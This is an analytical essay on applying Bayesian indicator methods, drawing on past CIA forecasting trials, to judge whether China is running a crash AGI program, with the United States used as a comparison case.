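The CIA's trials dealt with overlap mostly by merging items. In the 1967 trial, Zlotnick counted several reports of one event as one piece of evidence, and extra reports could only make the analyst more confident that the event had occurred. Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a 1969 trial whose master list combined "a high-level diplomatic probe" and "a war-related contact" with American officials into one event, because two analysts had described the same thing differently. When participants thought items overlapped, Schweitzer's office asked them to rate only one.

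Merging items leaves fewer of them, and Zlotnick found that having few items was itself a serious problem. American collection on Cuba in 1962 was massive but covered comparatively few subjects, so analysts had few opportunities to revise the odds.

### Necessary signs and sufficient signs

Some signs tell us more when they are missing than when they are present. The ambitious national plan in the earlier example raised the probability from 5% to only 5.6%. If the country had published no such plan, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and the probability would have fallen to 1.7%, a bigger drop than the one from failing to find a transfer of chips.

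The plan is close to a necessary sign, one that a crash program would almost always show. The transfer of chips is closer to a sufficient sign, one that almost never appears without a crash program. A sign can be both, neither, or only one. It is easy to mistake a necessary sign for a sufficient one. Huge data centres may well be necessary for a sprint to AGI, but to infer from them that China is sprinting, we would also need to know how often countries build them for other reasons. It is much safer to infer that a country without large data centres probably isn't sprinting, provided that outsiders would have noticed them.

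### What to do about a disputed prior

The examples so far have started from a probability of 5%, which some people in the debate about China won't accept. An analyst can address this disagreement by applying the same evidence to several starting probabilities.

| Prior | After five weak signs | After the strong sign | If the strong sign is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 8% | 51% | 3% |
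| 20% | 30% | 83% | 13% |

The table shows which disagreements matter for a decision. A government that considers a miss nine times as harmful as a false alarm has a 10% threshold for acting. For someone who starts at 1% or 5%, the strong sign raises their estimate to that threshold, but the five weak signs don't. Someone who starts at 20% is already over the threshold and stays over it even if the strong sign is absent. More signs of either kind won't change what that person wants to do, so it is more useful to discuss why they started at 20%.

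The usual starting point is a base rate, and the rarity of crash programs among state technology plans supports a low prior. But rarity is a weak guide when the circumstances are new. Zlotnick's Cuban exercise began with odds of ten to one against Soviet missiles, partly because the Soviet Union had never shipped strategic missiles to another country, yet it shipped them to Cuba in 1962.

Experts can disagree widely even when they have access to the same intelligence. On 30 August 1969, the CIA asked six senior analysts for the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China's nuclear facilities in September. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. A sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 23 to move someone from 20% to 85%, which is higher than the ratio for the chip transfer in the example.

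Zlotnick suggested that when the evidence is thin, the best an analyst can do may be to report how far it has shifted the odds. Two people with priors of 1% and 20% could then agree that the past year's evidence had doubled the odds of a Chinese crash program, while still disagreeing about how likely one was.

### The indicators validator

Many analysts don't want to invent probabilities to two decimal places. The indicators validator gives them a rougher way to do the same job. It is one of the techniques in the handbook that Heuer wrote with Randolph Pherson, and the training slides in Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012) set out the steps:

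1. List mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table.
2. Brainstorm indicators for each scenario and list them down the side.
3. Rate each indicator under each scenario as highly likely to appear, likely, possible, unlikely or highly unlikely.
4. Sort the indicators so that the most diagnostic are at the top, and check that every scenario has enough of them.
5. Remove those with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings.
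6. Track the rest, and look for new ones as events unfold.

A small illustrative version for three of the hypotheses might look like this:

| Indicator | Crash program | Industrial policy | Commercial race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state publishes an ambitious AI plan | Highly likely | Highly likely | Likely | Drop |
| The largest clusters mostly train frontier models | Highly likely | Unlikely | Highly likely | Keep, but only to test industrial policy |
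| A ministry moves chips between AI firms | Possible | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |

The main benefit is that the analyst has to fill in the columns they would otherwise ignore. Pherson Associates build this into their definition of an indicator, which is a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the thing they indicate. Their list for spotting a drug laboratory shows why the combination matters. Many houses have high electricity bills or covered windows, but few have both along with exhaust fans running in cold weather and deliveries of acetone in multi-gallon lots.

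The validator also has analysts reason in the right direction, by assuming a scenario and then judging how likely the indicator would be. Ramsey and Boerner's judges instead rated how credible an indicator made each hypothesis, on a scale from −2 to +2. A judge's opinion of the hypothesis can easily influence that kind of rating. Their exercise was still useful because, when the judges explained their disagreements, some were found to have been using different definitions of the hypotheses. New definitions removed much of the discrepancy.

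The verbal scale is imprecise because "highly unlikely" could mean 10% or 1%, which changes the likelihood ratio tenfold. An analyst using the validator can therefore keep the transfer of chips as an indicator without knowing whether it should raise a probability of 5% to 17% or to 68%. The fifth step can also discard necessary signs. It would drop a national plan that is highly likely under every scenario, although the plan's absence might be informative. Pherson Associates partly address this by having analysts ask whether an indicator is "necessary or just nice to have", so it makes sense to keep the necessary ones on a separate list. Analysis of competing hypotheses uses a similar matrix, but to weigh evidence that has already come in.

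### What the CIA's trials found

The case for using the mathematics came partly from experiments at the University of Michigan. Psychologists there gave people a series of fictional events and asked how much more likely each one would be before various wars than in peacetime. People typically put the odds of war at about 2 to 1 when their own ratings implied 19 to 1, and the odds of peace at about 6 to 1 when their ratings implied 19 to 1. Their conclusions were weaker than their own ratings supported. Some of this caution may have been reasonable if they suspected that the events overlapped, but the results are a reason not to dismiss weak signs altogether, since a large number of them can be decisive if they are independent.

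In 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence applied the method to the evidence that had been available before the Cuban missile crisis. The ratios were small. Friction between Havana and Moscow counted against missiles at 1 to 1.2. A Cuban official, possibly Che Guevara, was reported to have said that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases. That report was rated only 50% reliable and counted for missiles at 1.5 to 1. The odds went from ten to one against missiles in January 1962 to three to one against in mid-September, and were even by the end of the first week of October.

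The September result agreed with the official estimate of the time, which was wrong. The trend was more useful, because a policymaker who saw the odds of missiles rise that quickly would have had reason to worry before the calculation showed missiles were more likely than not. But the people who assigned the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome. Zlotnick later wrote that such replays should use the judgments analysts made at the time, though this is hard to do.

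Fisk's trial avoided hindsight by running while the question was still open. Each week in September 1969, the six analysts gave their intuitive probability of a Soviet attack on China. They also listed the events that had influenced them and estimated how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. A second probability for each analyst was calculated from these estimates. There was no attack, so the lower probability was the more accurate one, and for five of the six analysts the calculated figure was lower than the intuitive one every week.

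This is weaker support for the method than it sounds. The five whose calculated figures were lower had all started below 50%. The sixth had started at 85%, and his calculated figure was always higher than his intuitive estimate, so the method did worse in his case. One would expect this pattern if the calculation simply pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. Schweitzer reported that in his office's work, too, the formal procedure moved probabilities away from 50–50 faster and further than analysts' overall judgments did. Fisk himself did not claim that the method produced better forecasts.

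He was more confident about its value as a record of analysts' judgments. Before the trial, analysts who disagreed would accuse each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The trial left a record showing, for example, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing was irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that there would be no war. Chan and Johnson could do the same with the Alibaba chief executive's speech on superintelligence. Each would write down how likely the speech was if the Chinese state was pursuing AGI and how likely it was if only Alibaba was. They would probably still disagree, but other people could compare their estimates with the speeches of technology executives elsewhere.

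The trials also turned up difficulties that any account of Chinese policy would share. First, evidence becomes less relevant over time. Zlotnick pointed out that Soviet assurances about Cuba in the summer of 1962 could not bind Soviet policy forever, because governments make new decisions. Likewise, a phrase from China's 2017 AI plan is weaker evidence of what Beijing wants in 2026 than of what it wanted in 2017. Second, some events influence a decision instead of reflecting it. President Kennedy was more likely to warn publicly against putting missiles in Cuba if missiles were coming, so an analyst applying the method mechanically would count his warnings as evidence for missiles, even though he hoped they would prevent the shipment. For such cases, Zlotnick advised supposing that the odds were even before the event and asking directly what they would be after it. American export controls,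 or a loudly announced American race to AGI, would need the same care.

Schweitzer's Office of Political Research later published regular Bayesian reports on possible wars in Vietnam, on the Sino-Soviet border and in the Middle East. Readers liked them, though he thought the clear charts might be more of a reason than the forecasts. The reports had successfully predicted only "non-events", so nobody could say how well the method would have warned of a real attack. When the charts named the participants, a few analysts cheated by adjusting their ratings to get the answer they wanted. The office took the names off the main charts and gave everyone a separate, signed chart for their hunches, which almost entirely solved the problem.

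## Signs that ordinary state support also produces

Public arguments that China has a crash AGI program usually rest on a few signs: national plans, state money, new data centres, institutes named after AGI, and meetings between leaders and company founders, some of whom say that AGI is their goal. These signs are real, but ordinary industrial support can produce most of them and commercial competition can produce the rest. There is enough history to estimate roughly how often this happens.

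### National plans with dated targets

Chinese planners set dates for almost everything, so the dated adoption targets in the AI+ Opinions of August 2025 are weak evidence of urgency, although a government in a hurry would certainly set dates too. In 2012 the State Council set a target of five million electric and plug-in hybrid cars by 2020. The chip strategy of 2014 had goals for 2030. Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing, had its deadline in the title, and when the State Council launched Internet+ in 2015, it set goals for 2018 and 2025.

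None of those four plans began as a crash program, and all of them had dates. The usual correction for small samples changes four out of four to 5/6, or 0.83, so even if every crash program published dated targets, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. Four famous plans are not a random sample, but a major Chinese plan without a date would be hard to find.

A date for reaching some level of AI ability would be much more informative. The nearest thing in recent Chinese policy is a January 2026 manufacturing initiative. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, nine agencies set a target of three to five general-purpose industrial models in use in manufacturing by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents. The target is for the number of models in use, so mediocre models could meet it.

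AI was a minor part of Internet+ in 2015, and ten years later it had its own national plan, AI+. The uses have changed less. American Affairs describes the AI in Internet+ as mainly for cars, factories and homes, all of which would also fit into AI+.

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the March 2026 plan, against six in the 2021 plan. American Affairs puts the increase at nearly fivefold, which would mean about eleven mentions in 2021, so even word counts are less objective than they look. Another DigiChina contributor, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation.

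This is good evidence that AI matters more to Beijing than it did, but we would expect that under either a crash program or an adoption policy. Other technologies have also become higher priorities. Commercial spaceflight had one passing mention in the 2021 plan and is now one of ten "new industries". The planners put robots with AI in the same tier as quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and nuclear fusion, but nobody concludes from this that China has a crash program for each.

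The planners ask only for "exploration" of ways to reach AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina collection, points out that the Government Work Report, which sets out the year's tasks, doesn't mention AGI. She concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The omission is slight evidence against a crash program, because a government would normally list an urgent goal among the year's tasks unless it wanted to hide the goal.

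### State funds and local subsidies

China set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $8.2 billion. The first national chip fund, in 2014, raised more, about 139 billion yuan, when the chip effort was still ordinary industrial policy. China normally creates a state fund for an industry it considers strategic, so the existence of one for AI is almost no evidence of a crash AGI program.

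How the funding is distributed is slightly more informative. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own funds to get national funding, which gives local officials a reason to show results. This spreads investment around the country and makes provinces compete for companies. A government trying to reach AGI quickly would have more reason to concentrate its money on the few teams most likely to succeed.

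Local governments have their own AGI programs, such as the one Shanghai adopted in April 2025. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other cities and provinces also issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power to train models. Vouchers are usually worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Some places provide free office space and loan guarantees for founders as well.

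Local AGI subsidies are weak evidence about what the central government wants. Electric car subsidies are the natural baseline for ordinary state support. The central government subsidised buyers from around 2010 to the end of 2022, and cities added their own subsidies, often in ways that helped the local carmaker. According to American Affairs, local officials compete this way because they win promotion through visible achievements in whichever sectors the centre has designated as strategic, and they copy policies that worked elsewhere. Such an official would put AGI in a program's name if that appealed to AI companies.

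The terms of a city's AI subsidies can be better evidence of its aims than the fact that it offers them. Hangzhou pays a company one million yuan for making a model open source and five million for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. Beijing's vouchers refund 40% of the cost of Chinese computing power but only 30% of the cost of foreign computing power. Evidently, Hangzhou wants industry to adopt AI and Beijing wants to rely less on foreign chips. If either city mainly wanted the most capable model soon, it would be odd to reward factory software so generously or to make the better, foreign chips relatively more expensive.

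### Data centres

China's AI computing capacity grew 177% in a year to reach 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. Growth that fast can look like an emergency effort.

Solar power, however, shows that Chinese industrial policy can produce very fast growth without a crash program. According to Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, China installed 55 gigawatts of solar in 2021, then 88, 216, 278 and 315 in the next four years. Installations rose about 145% in 2023 alone. These figures are annual additions, whereas Xinhua's is for total capacity, so the comparison is loose. Chinese factories can now make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, roughly three times what the country installed in 2025.

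Local officials have overbuilt data centres too. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, writes that local governments raced to build them to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply the power or whether anyone needed the capacity. A crash program also wastes money, but by funding several technical approaches at once, whereas these governments paid for the same thing many times over. The central government is trying to stop this duplication in its new Five-Year Plan.

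Officials describe the next round of spending as economic stimulus. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that computing networks should receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies. The investment is part of a "Six Networks" program, which Beijing hopes will expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. Planners expect to spend more on gas, water and heating pipes under cities, about 5 trillion yuan. The power grid should also get more, over 5 trillion, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). The Straits Times' *Six Networks* cites an estimate of more than 26 trillion yuan for the whole program, which would make computing about 15% of it.

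Data centres are weak evidence of a crash AGI program. The size of individual clusters is somewhat better evidence, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of closely connected chips. By the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips. According to Brookings, American companies have been building clusters with hundreds of thousands.

### Institutes with AGI in their names

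The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI, is probably the best single piece of evidence that some part of the Chinese state wants AGI. It began in 2020 with state backing, and CSET says it openly aims at AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and has recruited about 30 top scientists who trained at leading American and British universities. He told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

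That effort was a crash program, but Zhu was describing his own project to the people who could fund it, and scientists in that position tend to stress their work's importance. It matters more whether the officials agreed with him. If they had, we would expect far more than 30 senior recruits, and some sign that other institutes had to give up people or computers to BIGAI.

BIGAI has also chosen to pursue what it calls "small data, big task" research, which draws on the study of the brain, instead of the large language models that most American companies favour. This could fit a crash program, since a government that couldn't risk choosing the wrong approach might fund an unfashionable one alongside the main one. It fits at least as well with a research institute whose director has his own theory of intelligence. To treat it as a sign of a crash program, an analyst would have to find one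 authority funding both approaches to meet the same deadline.

Chinese universities had AGI projects long before anyone suspected a national sprint. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes an "artificial brain" project that ran at Xiamen University from 2008 to 2011. The researcher Hugo de Garis started it with about 20 people. A professor in Wuhan has sponsored annual Chinese AGI conferences since 2016.

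BIGAI's name is weak evidence because the Chinese term for "general AI" is ambiguous. Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term usually refers to a search for more broadly capable AI. BIGAI's existence does make a pure adoption policy less likely, because adoption wouldn't require such an institute. It fits hedging well and hardly changes the odds of a crash program.

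### Leaders meeting founders, and founders who want AGI

Xi Jinping's meeting with leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing in February 2025 is almost no evidence of a state AGI program, even though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a few weeks after the company released R1. Xi had held a similar meeting in November 2018, when private companies were worried about their place in the economy. The speakers in 2025 included executives from Huawei and the carmaker BYD, as well as the chairman of New Hope, which makes animal feed and raises pigs, but Liang did not speak. The meeting suggests that Xi wanted private business to feel appreciated.

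Brookings describes Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who gave his speech on superintelligence in September 2025, as exceptions among Chinese AI developers in declaring AGI their aim. American Affairs adds the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, who have both said their mission is to reach AGI by building larger language models. With leaders of four well-known companies stating this aim, it seems less exceptional than Brookings suggests.

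Their American counterparts talk this way without any government asking them to. OpenAI's official mission is to build AGI that benefits humanity. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted something equivalent to AGI within one to two years, and in February OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing". Such statements help attract investors and researchers whatever the state is doing. They are reasonable evidence of a commercial race rather than a pure adoption policy, but they don't help distinguish a commercial race from a crash program, because founders would say the same in both.

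### The national computing grid

Some recent Chinese projects are harder to classify. In July 2026, officials and engineers at a conference in Shanghai described a plan to join the country's data centres into one national grid. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that the aim is to let people use computing power as easily as electricity.

Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out three stages. In the first, the authorities are putting the country's computing resources into one real-time database, and about 70% of that work is done. Over the next five years, the network should start to coordinate tasks within companies and between those that agree to cooperate. In the last stage, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where the work was happening. Gao thought this could take one or two decades.

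A government planning to reach AGI soon wouldn't wait until the 2040s to get its computers working together. An earlier report, Asia Today's *중국, AI 패권 겨냥 500조 투입 데이터센터망 구축…엔비디아 입지 축소 압박*, suggests more haste over part of the work. The Korean article, which relays Bloomberg, describes a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan and connect the scattered sites by 2028. State telecom companies would run most of the data centres, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese. The plan was still at an early stage, and its purpose was to spread AI through medicine, transport and city management.

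The argument for treating the grid as a sign is that it would make a later crash program easier. A state that can see every large cluster and send work to it is better placed to reserve clusters for one laboratory. So far, China can't do much of this. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 (a PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). A national platform had made 110,000 PFLOPS of that, about 7%, available for central scheduling.

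The shortage of good chips caused by export controls is also an ordinary reason to build the grid, which Schaefer explains as a way to send work to data centres that would otherwise sit partly idle. The grid suits many small jobs better than one enormous one, because chips hundreds of kilometres apart exchange data too slowly for the usual way of training a frontier model. A government can also want control over AI without running an AGI program. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread AI use that they can "monitor and steer" throughout the economy.

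At the same conference, the state-backed company Sugon announced a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. The cluster would be more useful for a sprint to AGI than the grid would be. But American firms build clusters of that size for commercial reasons, so an analyst would need to know who can use Sugon's cluster and on what terms.

A state would be likely to build out its grid if it were hedging or pursuing ordinary industrial policy, and somewhat less likely to if it were running a crash program, because of the timetable. For now, the buildout should leave the estimated odds of a crash program roughly unchanged.

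### The National Data Group

On 20 October 2026 China founded the National Data Group, a company directly controlled by the central government. Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended and said the company would help China seize opportunities in AI. Ding also runs the semiconductor strategy, so his presence might seem to connect the company to a crash AGI program. Frontier models need high-quality data, and a central company that could collect it from ministries and hospitals would be useful in such a program.

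The company's history makes this look less dramatic. IT之家's *全新央企国家数据集团在雄安新区成立* dates the preparations to early 2025 and says that local governments had already created more than 100 data companies. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, writes the rules, while the new company is supposed to run the market. Officials have complained for years that government data is held by separate departments whose staff are unwilling, afraid or unable to share it.

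New central state-owned companies aren't rare either. The National Data Group brought their number to 100. *新央企「國家數據集團」成立 肩負重任究竟做啲乜？*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, places it in a series that Beijing has created in strategic sectors, including a logistics company in 2021. According to the article, the data company might, for example, process a city's traffic records so that navigation apps can predict congestion, carmakers can train driving systems and developers can choose sites for shops.

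The case remains open for two reasons. IT之家 expects the company's business to include scheduling computing power, which would give it both data and some control over computing. Also, nobody yet knows who its main customers will be. Selling data to anyone who pays would be ordinary market-building, but giving one or two model developers free access to records that nobody else could get would be a reason to reconsider whether this is part of a crash program.

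### CSET's watchboard

In July 2022, Hannas and colleagues at CSET built a prototype "watchboard" to track Chinese progress toward general AI systematically and alert analysts to it. They started with a database of Chinese organisations and scientists, then wrote lists of indicators and of Chinese and English keywords. These were to be run periodically against both the database and a large collection of academic papers, as well as in news and web searches.

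They had to write the indicators themselves. They explained that lists exist for weapons of mass destruction, but there was none for general AI because people disagreed about the goal and had no precedents. They called their own lists a first attempt. The lists were meant to identify who in China was taking which steps toward general AI. A university department with a modest grant would rightly count for that purpose, but a list that finds such departments won't necessarily find a crash program.

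One of the lists has 31 general indicators. The table pairs some of them with the ordinary events that would also trigger them.

| Indicator | Ordinary causes | Value as a sign of a crash program |
|---|---|---|
| Increased budgets | Any growing industry | Very low |
| Expansion of physical plant | Cities building data centres to meet targets | Very low |
| AGI seminars | Academic societies, which have held AGI conferences since 2008 | Very low |
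| Published statements about an "AI arms race" | Commentators and lobbyists in several countries | Very low |
| Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it | Routine model training | None |
| Concentrations of computing resources | Cloud companies competing for customers | Useful if the state moved the chips |
| Movements of known researchers | Start-ups hiring professors | Useful if the state assigned them |
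| "Disappearance" of researchers or lines of research | Companies that stop publishing | Useful if it happens at many places at once |
| "Black" AI programs | Small classified military projects | High for a large program, but outsiders would seldom see one |

So perhaps four of the 31 pass, and three of those need an extra condition. A separate list of 20 research topics does even worse, because it includes subjects like explainability and virtual reality that academics study everywhere. A topic can show what interests researchers, but not how badly the state wants the result. The best candidate on that list is an "AGI roadmap", if the state wrote it and attached money and dates.

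Hannas and colleagues tested the system on two places and called the test at Xiamen University a success and the other a failure. At Xiamen, they searched for signs that AGI research had resumed after de Garis's project. They found a new AI institute, a professor who had talked about the key to AGI, and 93 papers co-written with people at Tencent. They did not find a "hot" AGI program, but said that this was "likely a distinction without a difference" because the university was clearly moving toward such research. It is hard to see what finding would have counted against the hypothesis. It would have helped to write down the rival explanation, that these were signs of an ordinary and ambitious computer science department.

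A large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan in May 2021, and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute soon used it for a "general artificial intelligence" project, but Hannas and colleagues failed to notice until later. Looking back, they found several clues that they had missed or set aside. One was a brain-mapping grant of about $10.2 million, when similar grants averaged less than $120,000. Another was that a single school at Wuhan University ranked second in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020. However, their table shows that the school had ranked first in 2015, so its 2020 ranking could hardly have shown that Wuhan was emerging as a new centre. The grant was unusual, but it would have pointed an analyst toward neuroscience.

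### The United States as a control

A good way to test a list of signs is to try it on a country whose situation is better known. For example, an analyst in Beijing could apply the usual signs to the United States, which has an open press, companies that publish their accounts, and a loud public argument about AI policy.

An analyst would start with Stargate, which Donald Trump announced at the White House in January 2025 alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies said they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help. The analyst would then see that four American technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than China expects to invest in its computing networks in five years. Asia Today cautions that building is cheaper in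 China, but the analyst could reasonably ignore that difference when the spending gap is this large.

The next sign is a national plan. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order requiring the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. No Chinese document on AI in the public debate makes such a direct comparison. Zhu's remark about bombs and satellites comes closest, but he made it as a scientist asking for support.

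More of these signs appeared in autumn 2026. Trump met the heads of the main AI companies in late September, and they agreed on a safety accord. On 29 September he signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Five days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) quotes him. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, who heads the American intelligence agencies, said that "the risk of not being first is high". The vice president and the defense secretary are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

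The analyst would probably report that the United States had a crash program for superintelligence directed by its intelligence chief. They would have better evidence for this than most American commentators have for a Chinese program. Local computing vouchers are the only item on the list they would struggle to find an American equivalent for, because American Affairs says the United States has no national voucher scheme.

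Most of this evidence is weak. The September order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. Anyone who tracks American intentions by counting words would therefore see a surge of interest in superintelligence in October 2026 that came entirely from the order. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force isn't a research laboratory. It has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the role the federal government should play. A government already running a crash program would have decided that role. The accord is voluntary, and the measures it covers wouldn't make AGI arrive sooner. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* lists them as internal controls, outside audits and talks about safety standards.

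Competing companies and their investors provide most of the money for Stargate and the other data centres. The Genesis Mission is a state program with a deadline, but its goal is to speed up science using AI, and the deadline is for a working platform rather than AGI.

The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models is harder to explain as ordinary state support. It put national security ahead of the company's freedom to choose its customers, and presumably cost the company some business. Overriding a firm in this way is one feature of a crash program. But the order restricted access to existing models, and a government that feared theft or misuse would do the same even if it had no wish to speed up the next model. If the ban also kept foreign researchers away from the models, it might even have delayed the next one.

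The analyst in Beijing could object that the United States isn't a reliable comparison, because a state might run a crash program through private contractors and call it competition. The Genesis Mission and the June order do show that Washington is willing to direct some of the work. But the signs on the list don't show that officials set the companies a goal, moved resources between them or made them give something up, and the analyst would need evidence of that to support the objection.

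Suppose the analyst initially put the probability of a crash program at 5%, then found six of the signs and judged each twice as likely with a crash program as without one. Treating the signs as independent, they would multiply the odds by 64 and mistakenly arrive at 77%. If each sign were only 1.1 times as likely, which is closer to what the baselines suggest, the same calculation would give about 8.5%. An American analyst who reaches 77% for China this way should also apply the method to the United States.

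## Signs that would separate a crash program from ordinary policy

The best signs of a crash program are sacrifices that make sense only if a government values AGI more than what it gives up. An analyst in Beijing looking for such sacrifices in the United States would find few, however many data centres American companies built.

Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference. It differs slightly from a costly signal, which someone sends to convince an audience. Beijing might prefer to hide a crash program, but it could hardly run one without making choices like these, and outsiders would have a chance of seeing some of them.

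### What makes a choice informative

Suppose a measure would bring AGI *g* months closer, at a cost *c* in other things the government wants, such as growth or chip self-reliance. The measure may also have benefits *b* that have nothing to do with AGI. If the government values each month at *w*, it should take the measure when *wg* + *b* is greater than *c*, which is to say when

*w* > (*c* − *b*) / *g*.

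A government that takes the measure shows that *w* is at least this large, and one that refuses shows that *w* is smaller.

National plans are almost no evidence of how highly a government values AGI (*w*) because they cost so little to produce, and data centres are little evidence because they can pay for themselves. Refusals can also be hard to interpret, because a government that values AGI highly could still refuse a measure that would badly damage another aim or hardly bring AGI closer.

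### Chan's three tests

Kyle Chan's February 2026 essay on whether China cares about AGI ends with three tests of this kind, which he considers more important than official statements. Chan argued that if Beijing were sprinting to AGI:

- It would have moved faster to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. Instead, it was cautiously balancing imports against support for Chinese chipmakers.
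- It would centralise computing power. He saw no signs that it was taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.
- It would push developers toward closed models to protect China's advantage. Instead, it was promoting open source, and leading laboratories were still releasing open versions of their most powerful models.

He added that a sudden change on these points would be worth noticing. Since then, Beijing has kept most of the chips out and left the data centres with their owners, but it has proposed export licences for the most advanced models.

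### Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong

Chinese alternatives still can't match Nvidia's H200 for training, even though it isn't Nvidia's newest chip. In December 2025, Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. The conditions include a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

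Beijing then imposed its own limits. The first H200s under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story that relies on unnamed sources.

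An H200 performs roughly a quadrillion calculations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, according to Nvidia's specifications. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore add about 600 EFLOPS, which is more than a quarter of the 2,185 EFLOPS that Xinhua reported for the whole country in June, if the official figure uses the same precision. Chinese companies clearly want H200s, since CNA reports that a server with eight of them cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times the price a year earlier.

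American officials don't seem to have caused this delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export licences had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Beijing apparently had the chance to greatly expand its computing capacity within months and turned it down.

China's refusal of the Nvidia chip is good evidence against a crash AGI program, but it has several possible explanations. It would be expected under a crash program for chips, because every Nvidia chip that China lets in takes an order from a domestic supplier, and also under ordinary support for self-reliance. Officials might also fear hidden backdoors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in another chip, the H20, and Nvidia denied having any backdoors. A government expecting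 a long race might also avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. This guidance makes more sense as protection for domestic chipmakers, with an exception for work that their chips do badly, than as a defence against backdoors. If backdoors were the main worry, it would be strange to allow Nvidia's chips in the laboratories that train the country's best models. The guidance also suggests that officials care about frontier training to some extent.

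The biggest weakness of the test is that Chinese companies can train models abroad. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports for the Asia Society from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese laboratories reach through offshore partners. James adds that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to about 100,000 H200s, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. If a laboratory can train in Southeast Asia, keeping chips out of Shenzhen delays AGI less, so *g* in the formula is smaller and the refusal is weaker evidence about *w*.

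Some invented numbers show how much access to chips abroad matters. Suppose Beijing would keep out this many chips in 60% of cases without a crash program and, if Chinese firms had no access to chips abroad, in 10% of cases with one. The refusal would then lower the probability of a crash program from 5% to 0.9%. If offshore training raises the 10% to 30%, the probability falls only to 2.6%. If Beijing also stopped its companies from training abroad, that would be much stronger evidence against a crash program, because Beijing would be giving up the speed altogether.

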